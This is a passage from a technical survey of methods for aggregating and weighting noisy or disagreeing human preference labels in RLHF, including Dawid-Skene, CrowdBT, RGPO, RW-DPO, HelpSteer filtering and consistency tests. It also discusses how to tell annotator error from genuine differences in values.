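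A cruder method, used in some projects, is to keep a running score for each annotator. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, tested a rule from a working system for sorting products on shop receipts. Every annotator starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 when the annotator agrees with the weighted vote and falls by 0.1 otherwise, but always stays between 0 and 2.

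The test simulated 1,500 items with two possible labels and 12 annotators. Five annotators were experts (accuracy 0.85 to 0.97), five were mediocre (0.58 to 0.72) and two were right at most half the time (0.35 to 0.50). Each item received three, five or seven votes. Over 60 runs, Dawid-Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote. The running score matched majority vote with three votes per item, and was less than one point more accurate with five and about two points more accurate with seven.

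The score barely helped because nearly everyone reached the upper limit of 2. An annotator who agrees with the vote 65% of the time gains 0.03 per item on average and so reaches the limit after roughly 33 items, while with three votes per item each annotator labels about 375 items. The median final weight was 2.0 for both experts and mediocre annotators, although under the log-odds rule an expert with an accuracy of 0.91 should count almost four times as much as an annotator with 0.65. With three votes per item, even the two worst annotators ended at 1.9, because each annotator's own label was one of the three votes used to score them.

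Better labels also produced better classifiers. Training the most accurate model on Dawid-Skene labels instead of majority labels raised its F₁ score, a measure of accuracy, by 1.2 to 1.8 points. For a simpler model, the difference was less than a point. Removing the two worst annotators reduced Dawid-Skene's lead in recovering labels to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The simulated annotators erred independently on items with definite answers. These conditions are ideal for Dawid-Skene, so its lead could be smaller on real preference data. The running score failed because any score that rises steadily towards a cap will stop distinguishing good annotators from fair ones.

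### Reliability inside the Bradley-Terry model

Dawid-Skene treats every pair as equally difficult, but people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. CrowdBT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, adds annotator reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, give its formula for the probability that annotator k prefers the first response:

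P = η_k σ(d) + (1 − η_k) σ(−d),

where d is the difference between the two scores. An annotator with η = 1 follows the ordinary model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 tends to pick the worse response. The method fits the scores and all the η values together. To steady the fit when data are sparse, it adds an imaginary item that has won once and lost once against every real item, which pulls the scores towards each other.

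Another way to model reliability is to give each annotator u a precision λ_u:

P = σ(λ_u · d).

Multiplying all scores by 10 and dividing every λ by 10 would leave these probabilities unchanged. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, therefore suggest fixing the average precision at 1. In this model, λ scales an annotator's influence on the scores, as a weight would, but it also changes the annotator's predicted error rate.

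The two models describe different kinds of mistake, as the probability of picking the better response shows.

| Difference in utility | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | CrowdBT, η = 0.8 | Precision, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 80% | 99% |

In the precision model, annotators with a low λ make mistakes on close pairs but rarely on obvious ones. CrowdBT allows mistakes on any pair, which fits annotators who sometimes click without reading. Under the precision model, one careless click on an obvious pair is strong evidence of a low λ.

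Both models estimate an annotator's reliability from how well their choices fit scores that other people's comparisons also help determine. Two annotators therefore don't need to judge the same pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects their items. A reward model connects items through its shared parameters, but it may also learn an annotator's mistakes, which then look like consistent choices.

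Xie and colleagues proved that estimating each annotator's precision gives less variable scores than assuming everyone is equally precise, if annotators differ in precision, the model is correct and data are plentiful. The gain on real data was small. They used 12,728 judgements by 624 people about which of two texts was harder to read, and compared the resulting rankings with known reading levels. The rank correlation was 0.37 to 0.38 with estimated precisions, 0.35 with CrowdBT and 0.34 with ordinary Bradley-Terry. Ignoring ties, a rise from 0.34 to 0.375 puts fewer than two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. People made only about 20 judgements each on average, which is little data for estimating precision.

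Reliability estimates are more useful when some annotators are very poor. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a variant called BBQ, in which rater r judges properly with probability q_r and otherwise flips a coin:

P = q_r σ(d) + (1 − q_r)/2.

This is CrowdBT with η = (1 + q)/2, so it can ignore a rater's choices but never reverse them. Each EM round calculates the probability that a given choice was a real judgement. For a rater with q = 0.8, that probability is 88% if the current scores gave the chosen item a 90% chance of winning, and 44% if they gave it a 10% chance. The method then weights each choice by this probability when it updates the scores, and sets each rater's new q to the average of their probabilities, adjusted by a prior. The prior keeps q from going to an extreme when a rater has made few comparisons.

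In one test, people compared images from 28 compression systems. Only some of the raters had passed checks of their eyesight and display. The researchers resampled the raters 10,000 times and recorded how often each method put the official winner first.

| Raters | Bradley-Terry, reliability ignored | CrowdBT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the checks | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Did not pass | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
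| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

With good raters, modelling reliability made almost no difference, and CrowdBT did slightly worse than the model that ignores reliability. On a dataset of over 100,000 comparisons of language models, CrowdBT found the winner in 82.7% of resamples, compared with 97.4% for that simpler model and 98.5% for BBQ. BBQ's advantage also disappeared when there were few raters or few comparisons from each. Correlations with the full official ranking hardly differed between methods, so the benefit was mostly in picking out the best system. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells such evaluations, and the company paid for the image study.

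Biases that many workers share are harder to handle. Bugakova and colleagues took the reading-difficulty data and added simulated workers who always chose the first text. As the number of these workers grew, every method lost accuracy except the researchers' own, factorBT, which models each worker's response to irrelevant features such as position. In another test, workers on a platform owned by the search company Yandex compared the first page of Google's results, which should have won easily, with the fifth page of Yandex's, without seeing the names. The researchers then added workers who always chose the left-hand page. Only factorBT and ordinary Bradley-Terry kept Google ahead however many were added. CrowdBT, which models workers' reliability but not this bias, was less robust than Bradley-Terry, which models neither.

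To apply FactorBT, users must specify in advance which features might bias people. It was less stable than CrowdBT when some workers favoured the left-hand page and others favoured Yandex. Randomising the order of responses separately for each annotator is a simpler defence against position bias, because people who always choose the left-hand response then stop agreeing with one another.

### What inconsistent annotators can reveal

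It may seem best to keep only the most consistent annotators, but their choices can hide how much better one response is. Under the precision model, the utility difference follows from the share P of comparisons that the better response wins:

d = (1/λ) · ln( P / (1 − P) ).

An annotator who always picks the better response has P = 1 whether the difference is slight or enormous, but when an annotator sometimes errs on close calls, how often they err shows how large the difference is.

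One comparison provides λ²P(1 − P) of statistical information about d. For a difference of 1, this is 0.20 at λ = 1, 0.44 at λ = 2.4, 0.17 at λ = 5 and 0.005 at λ = 10. The most informative annotator for this difference has a λ of about 2.4 and picks the better response about 92% of the time.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, used this idea to decide whom to ask. They simulated 21 people with precisions from 0 to 4 who compared restaurants, and at each step asked the person whose answer should reduce the expected error most. Over 100 questions this worked better than always asking the most consistent person. They first asked consistent people, whose answers quickly settled which restaurant was better, and then less consistent people to find out how much better it was.

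In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), the learner also decides when a question is worth asking. It chooses between recommending academic conferences and asking one of three professors which kind of paper is more relevant. In this simulation, choosing which professor to ask led to better recommendations than asking one at random.

Their example also shows that an annotator can be too inconsistent to help. One professor has a precision of 0.01 and so, given papers worth 8 and 5 points, picks the better one only 50.7% of the time. Estimating the 3-point difference with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 of this professor's answers.

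The benefit requires errors to become rarer as the utility difference grows, which is not true of random clicking. The developer must also know each person's precision, because the choices alone determine only the product of precision and utility difference.

### RGPO: reliability in the training loss

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which uses Dawid-Skene in language-model training. RGPO changes both the labels and the weights in the DPO loss.

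The method first reduces each judgement to one of three labels: first response better, second response better, or tie. It then runs Dawid-Skene with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator, so it can distinguish a person who often declares ties from one who picks the wrong response. It uses the most probable true label for training and drops the pair if that label is a tie. An annotator's reliability score q is the average of the three diagonal entries of their matrix, which are the probabilities of giving the right label for each true label.

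RGPO then measures how far the annotators agree on each pair. Leaving out those who declared a tie, it gives every vote a weight proportional to q and calculates the share P of the weight behind each response. The consistency of the pair is one minus the entropy of these shares:

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

The score s is 1 when all annotators agree and 0 when the weighted votes split evenly. The method then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by ½(tanh(s) + 1). With four equally reliable annotators, this factor is 0.88 for a unanimous vote, 0.59 for three against one and 0.50 for two against two.

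These vote weights are proportional to q, not to its log odds, so they can contradict the estimated labels. Suppose three annotators have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first disagrees with the other two. The first gets 43% of the vote and the other two together get 57%, so the pair gets almost the minimum factor. With these scores as accuracies, however, the log-odds calculation gives 80% confidence in the first annotator's label.

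Huang and colleagues used the helpfulness judgements from two datasets, MultiPref with 10,461 pairs and HelpSteer2 with 11,824. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each judgement's position in the record as a separate annotator. Six such annotators had scores from 0.48 to 0.70. On MultiPref the average score was 0.65, and the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs.

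The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses, SimPO and IPO. They tested each with and without RGPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks that measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and slightly lowered the other four. The next table gives the scores for the Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref.

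| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| DPO, all annotators equal | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| DPO without the least confident judgements | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| RGPO, loss weights only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO, estimated labels only | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| RGPO, complete | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the estimated labels. The loss weights alone did about as well as ordinary DPO, perhaps because they differ so little between a unanimous pair and an evenly split one. RGPO beat DPO at all six tested values of the constant that sets how steeply the loss weights rise. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 points with no clear trend, so chance may explain some of the difference between variants.

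RGPO helped most with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had damaged the model. The Llama model's Arena-Hard score fell from 36.9 to 6.1 without RGPO and to 26.1 with it, so the model did best on that benchmark before either kind of training.

Part of RGPO's improvement may also come from dropping contested pairs. It labels 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all annotators count equally, and therefore trains on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. Removing the least confident judgements is a weak comparison because it affects only 4% of judgements. A better test would drop an equal number of contested pairs without estimating annotator reliability. Until someone runs that test, we can't tell how much of RGPO's improvement comes from estimating reliability.

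### When each pair has only one label

Agreement rates cannot be computed for datasets with one label per pair and no annotator identities. Methods for such data usually rely on the model instead, treating a label as suspicious if it contradicts what the model has learned from the other comparisons.

The simplest correction does not try to find the wrong labels. If every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped, a developer can choose a loss that equals the clean loss on average. Let d be the DPO margin, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) the usual loss. The corrected loss is

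[ (1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed this version, rDPO, in 2024. Subtracting the loss for the opposite label cancels the average effect of flipped labels. But on a single comparison the corrected loss has no minimum: with ε = 0.2 it is −0.54 at a margin of 2, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. A large network that sees each pair once can therefore lower the loss by exaggerating every preference. The developer also has to get ε from a separate source, such as a sample of repeated labels.

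Other methods learn a weight for each comparison. Setting every weight to zero would minimise the loss, so the developer must require the method to keep a certain share of the data. In the simplest version, the method then drops the comparisons with the highest loss, which is the opposite of what the minimax rules do. A comparison can have a high loss because its label is wrong, the pair is difficult or the preference is unusual, so dropping such comparisons may remove a minority's views along with the mistakes.

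Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe several of these methods, including ROPO, which can discard a comparison but not reverse it. Their own method, RW-DPO, published in October 2026, can in principle do both. It gives comparison i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the observed label to

½ + (w_i − ½) m_i, with m_i = 2σ(d_i) − 1.

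The agreement m_i is close to 1 when the model strongly supports the label and close to −1 when the model strongly contradicts it. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the label irrelevant, and 0 reverses the label. This is the CrowdBT formula with a separate reliability for each comparison instead of each annotator.

With as many weights as labels, the model could explain any data, so a penalty has to discourage low weights. Writing u = −log w, the penalty is

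κu − u²/(2a) for u up to aκ, and aκ²/2 beyond that.

The penalty is zero at full reliability and at first rises at rate κ as reliability falls, so a comparison keeps a weight of exactly 1 if the model agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. The penalty then levels off, so it stays finite even when a label is reversed. Training starts from an ordinary DPO fit and alternates between updating the comparison weights with a closed-form formula and updating the model. The method divides the margins by their typical spread when it updates the weights, since otherwise it would flag more and more labels as the model became more confident.

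With the settings Luo and colleagues used for a language model, the penalty is too strong to allow reversals. A comparison with a standardised margin of −2 gets a weight of about 0.64. That is enough to cut the comparison's pull on the model from 0.88 to 0.07 if the actual margin is also −2.

The weights depend on the assumption that most labels are right. Reversing every label and replacing each w by 1 − w gives an identical fit, and starting from DPO selects the version that treats most labels as right. If annotators share a bias, DPO learns it first, and the method then flags the annotators who don't share it as unreliable.

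Even a perfect model can't reliably find every wrong label from one judgement per comparison. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true margin. That is 27% for a margin of 1 and 12% for a margin of 2. Identifying all the flips among n comparisons requires margins of about ln n. For 20,000 comparisons, the margins would have to be large enough for careful annotators to choose the better response 99.995% of the time, and few pairs of chatbot answers differ that clearly.

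For their main test, they randomly flipped some labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. A separate reward model compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
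| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO, another recent method, mixes the loss for each label with the loss for the opposite label, in proportions that depend on the margin. Both PLC-DPO and RW-DPO continued to perform well while DPO got steadily worse.

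RW-DPO and PLC-DPO more likely beat DPO by stopping the model from fitting contradictory comparisons too closely than by finding the flipped labels. Avoiding that overfitting would help whether or not those labels are wrong. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped comparisons, and of 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than they would by chance, yet it won just as often. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels.

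RW-DPO was much better at finding errors in simulations with a simple linear model. When only clear-cut comparisons were flipped, it flagged 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were correct. Real annotators probably err most on close calls, where errors are hardest to detect.

### Outside checks and incentives

Developers can avoid some of these problems by adding information from outside the labels. For example, they can show ordinary users answers from two models in random order, where one model is known to be better. Suppose careful users prefer the better model's answer 75% of the time, while careless users pick it 50% of the time. A user who picks it 60% of the time then appears to be careful in (0.60 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50) = 40% of comparisons.

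This works even if no two users see the same prompt, because the known difference between the models takes the place of overlapping labels. But it needs a lot of data. After 20 comparisons the estimate of 40% has a standard error of 44 percentage points, and reducing that to 10 points takes nearly 400 comparisons. The method also makes users look careless if they have good reasons to prefer the weaker model, such as its shorter answers.

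Check questions with known answers give a clearer result. If careful annotators answer 90% of them correctly and random clickers 50%, a pass mark of 15 out of 20 fails about 1% of the careful annotators and passes about 2% of the clickers. But only questions with a definite answer can serve as checks, and someone who checks facts carefully may still be careless about tone.

Developers can also pay annotators for quality, but paying them for agreement with colleagues can reward them for misreporting their preferences. An annotator who thinks the detailed answer is better, but expects 70% of colleagues to choose the brief one, earns more by choosing the brief one. The labels then agree more often, and any method that infers accuracy from agreement will overestimate their reliability. Bonuses for correct answers to check questions avoid this problem as long as annotators cannot tell which questions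 are checks.

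## Telling error from a difference in values

When people want different things, reliability weighting gives less influence to anyone with unusual tastes, however careful they are.

Suppose ten annotators judge 100 pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer is plainly better. In the other 50, both answers are correct, but one is brief and the other detailed. Seven annotators prefer brief answers, two prefer detailed ones, and each of these nine makes mistakes on 5% of pairs. The tenth chooses at random.

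| Annotators | Agreement with the majority | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| Seven who prefer brief answers | 95% | 2.9 |
| Two who prefer detailed answers | 50% | 0 |
| One who clicks at random | 50% | 0 |

The two dissenters side with the majority on nearly all the clear pairs and almost none of the contested ones, so they score no better than the random clicker. If all ten annotators count equally, brief answers win 73% of the votes on the contested pairs. With the log-odds weights they win 95%, and the fitted reward difference rises from 0.97 to 2.94. The training data then show near-unanimity where annotators' tastes were really split. Dawid-Skene and RGPO can make the same mistake, since both infer accuracy from agreement between annotators.

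Researchers sometimes exclude people who agree too little with the other annotators. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers left out one whose agreement with the other five was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among those five. The gap is small, and every group has a member who agrees least with the rest. Most disagreements among the remaining five were between a tie and a definite choice, so a person could look unreliable just by declaring ties more or less often than the others.

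### Three roles for annotators

Whether dissent counts as error depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts, including facts about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to decide, as representatives of the public. The table shows how Coyne's advice on selecting annotators and combining their answers translates into weights.

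| Role | Example question | What disagreement means | Suitable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Someone has misread what the designers want | Agreement with the designers' own answers |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Someone is wrong | Expertise or estimated accuracy |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | The community is divided | Each group's share of the community |
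| Authority to decide | Should the model take a side in a political controversy? | People need a fair way to settle the matter | Equal votes in a representative sample, perhaps adjusted for groups |

Reliability weights suit the first two rows. For the other two, Coyne argues that developers should not judge quality by agreement between annotators, because a representative group may well disagree. If developers want to know a community's views, removing outliers discards some of the views they are trying to learn.

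OpenAI gave its InstructGPT labelers the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing labelers. Coyne sees the authority role in methods that protect the worst-served group, such as the one by Ramesh and colleagues.

But a typical comparison covers several rows at once. One response may be more accurate and the other more polite, but the annotator gives only one verdict. Coyne therefore recommends asking about each quality separately and treating the answers according to the role that fits. This makes the weights easier to justify, but a developer who needs one reward must still decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to politeness. Coyne acknowledges this and notes that the three roles apply to that decision too. People may also disagree about which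 row a question belongs in. Some would call harmfulness a matter of fact and others a matter for the public to decide.

### Filtering as a weight of zero

Removing an annotator, a label or a whole pair gives it a weight of zero. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets have some of the best-documented filtering rules. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had three people rate the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale, and recruited two more if the first three differed by more than 2 points. They kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the roughly 10% of samples where even these differed by more than 2 points. The company supplying the annotators also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. In total, the project excluded about half of all annotations.

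*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applied similar rules to direct comparisons. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero option. If four annotators answer −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three labels are −1, 2 and 3. These span 4 points, which is too wide, so the pair is removed. The researchers also left a pair out of training if its average label rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1.

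They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' labels for the same pair) / (average squared gap if their labels were matched at random).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Labels included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| Closest three, without widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs averaging zero | 0.878 |

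Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used nearly the same rules for 40,476 pairs and reached 0.890.

The filter itself causes part of these increases, because it selects pairs whose labels agree before kappa measures that agreement. If three annotators chose among the six options at random, kappa would be 0 over all pairs. But 28% of pairs would by chance have labels within 2 points of each other, and kappa on those pairs would be 0.83. Removing the pairs that average zero would raise it to 0.86. The real labels were far from random, with an unfiltered kappa of 0.489, and that figure is the better guide to how much the annotators agreed.

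With five labels, the rule can't reject any pair, because at least three labels must favour the same response and labels on the same side are never more than 2 points apart. If the labels are −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3, the rule keeps 1, 2 and 3 and records that the second response is better. Two annotators clearly preferred the first response, but the training label doesn't show this. With four labels, the rule also always keeps a pair that splits 3–1, but discards the dissenting label.

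Dropping whole pairs that averaged zero causes a different problem, because the reward model then trains on fewer examples of responses that should get nearly equal scores. These pairs made up 22% of those left after the first filter.

Wang and colleagues filter their data because noisy labels can confuse a reward model. They note that annotators can also differ because of subjectivity or individual preference, and say they chose the 2-point limit to balance noise against the amount of data kept. Another dataset, *Omni-Reward* (2025), dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus.

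Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement for its 2022 dataset. It banned a few for very poor data, but otherwise chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a similar return to a smaller, more heavily filtered dataset. Coyne classes this as the evidence role.

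In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same 70-billion-parameter base model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's data. Filtering may account for only part of the difference, because HelpSteer2 also contains responses from newer models and uses ratings instead of simple choices. RewardBench labels one response in each pair as better, so it can't show whether filtering has removed a legitimate minority view.

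### What disagreement contains

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotators' labels for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. It called a pair contested if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs were contested.

They then examined samples of the contested pairs by hand and noted every likely cause of disagreement. Response length played a part in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth of both. Factual and other errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Overall, they attributed more than 75% of disagreements at least partly to taste or to different readings of the prompt. These shares are approximate, since the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of 0.59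 and 0.58). Still, the results are evidence against treating most dissent as carelessness.

They also trained Bradley-Terry reward models, either on the majority's choice for each pair or on every individual label. The table shows the average probability that a model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
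|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Annotators preferred opposite responses | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The models predicted preferences almost as confidently for pairs that annotators disagreed on as for pairs they agreed on. Training on every label lowered their confidence overall but hardly helped them distinguish the two kinds of pair. Keeping the dissenting labels is therefore not enough to identify contested pairs if the model can only give each response a single score.

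Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that predict a spread of scores for each response. They measured how often a model rated a strongly contested pair as more contested than another pair, where guessing gives 50%. On MultiPref, an ordinary reward model scored 46% and their version scored 62%, and both were equally accurate at predicting choices. 62% is too low for reliable decisions about single pairs, but it could help a developer choose which pairs to send to more annotators.

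Automatic evaluation can hide disagreement between annotators. A language model acting as judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. Benchmarks that use such judges may therefore reward a model for siding with one group of annotators.

People can also disagree because two responses are close in quality. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons that several people had judged: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a selection covering the full range, and a random sample. The model trained on the full range was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement comparisons was by far the least accurate.

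The choice of data also affected what the models learned. Scores from the full-range model had a rank correlation of 0.74 with experts' ratings of relevance, compared with 0.51 for the high-agreement model. For factual consistency, the high-agreement model did better, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.35. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary has an obvious flaw, so a model trained only on such pairs learns superficial lessons. The test comparisons were a random sample, which may have favoured training sets with a similar mix. The study covers one task and small datasets, but its results are evidence against both keeping only agreed pairs and seeking out the most contested ones.

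Asking for a single winner can also create disagreement between people who would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. They give the example of Malaysia's year of independence, which may be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing only one would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted.

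The figure of 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that the choices reflected different cultural perspectives, although the participants' written reasons give some support for that interpretation. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, and one could still give the second-place response a high score. Their method of asking is still useful, because a forced choice can't distinguish "both are fine" from "only this one is acceptable".

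### Tests that need no majority

To separate carelessness from unusual taste, a developer can compare annotators with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues describe several such tests:

- Show the same item again later. A changed answer suggests that the person had no settled opinion or was not paying attention.
- Swap the order of the two responses. Someone who always picks the one on the left will now choose the other response.
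- Reword the item without changing its meaning. A changed answer suggests that the wording influenced the judgement.

If an annotator gives their usual answer with probability q each time, the chance of the same choice on two occasions is

c = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = ½ + ½√(2c − 1) if q is at least ½.

In the example with ten annotators, all nine careful ones, including the two who prefer detailed answers, repeat their choice 91% of the time. The random clicker does so 50% of the time. This test therefore distinguishes the random clicker from the two who prefer detailed answers, which agreement with the majority could not do.

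Two annotators with the same preferences and the same q would agree with each other as often as each agrees with their own earlier answers. If they agree less often than that, their preferences probably differ.

Real annotators are often less consistent than those in the example. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them, which gives a q of about 0.8 by the formula above. Consistency was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences, which gives slight ones a weight of zero.

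*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two responses were, then rate them again after a long delay with the order swapped. The paper reports that each person's ratings were highly stable. But the correlation between different people's ratings was only 0.45 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.69 for similarity of form. We would expect this pattern if people interpreted the question differently.

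Rewording a prompt can greatly change how a person rates it. Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. Across three pairs of prompts that one researcher had judged equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Since only one researcher made that judgement, some raters may have noticed real differences between the prompts.

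Annotators' written reasons, including those in *Hidden Consensus*, are weak evidence that a choice reflected a firm preference, so they can't replace these tests. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers asked 50 people to choose between responses and, four times per person, secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Thirty-nine noticed none of the swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected.

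### Weighting annotators by their own consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score based on these tests:

L = Σ over annotators a of (consistency of a) × (loss on a's comparisons).

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on how robots should behave in social situations, combines participants' answers by weighting each person by their consistency. Participants answered 20 of 1,800 scenarios a second time, and the share of consistent answers became their weight.

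In two-way comparisons, using the raw share as the weight gives random clicking too much influence. The random clicker in the example would get a weight of 0.50, more than half the 0.91 given to each careful annotator. Converting c to q and using the log-odds weight from the previous section reduces the clicker's weight to zero. The nine careful annotators then count equally, and brief answers win 75% of the weighted vote on contested pairs, close to their actual 7–2 split.

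This estimate requires many repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, and estimate that repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost. With 20 repeats and a true c of 0.68, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Within one standard error, q ranges from 0.70 to 0.87 and the log-odds weight from 0.8 to 1.9. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to identify many random clickers, but too few to rank careful annotators precisely.

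The evidence that such weights would matter comes mainly from PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues split its annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, which drew five annotators at a time, using only the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Some of the changes may therefore be due to chance or to the smaller pool.

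A larger problem is that this analysis measured consistency across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, rather than by repeating questions. It divided the variance of an annotator's ratings on that theme by the variance of a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme would therefore look inconsistent. The measure may partly reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts, so it is weak support for treating the stricter ratings as more accurate.

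Backgrounds and attitudes explained almost none of the differences in this measure, so weights based on it would probably not suppress the views of a particular demographic group. They would still shift the results towards stricter views of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

When annotators have the authority to decide, even an accurate measure of their consistency may not justify weighting them unequally. Elections, for example, do not give less weight to voters who change their minds. A developer could reasonably exclude random clicks because they express no view, but would need a further argument for giving less weight to undecided annotators.

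The main objection to these tests is that they don't detect a stable bias. An annotator who always chooses the longer response will do so after a delay, in either order and under most rewordings. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the designers meant something broader, will also choose consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient. To detect different interpretations, they suggest interviewing annotators about how they apply the criteria and checking whether particular items work differently for different groups.

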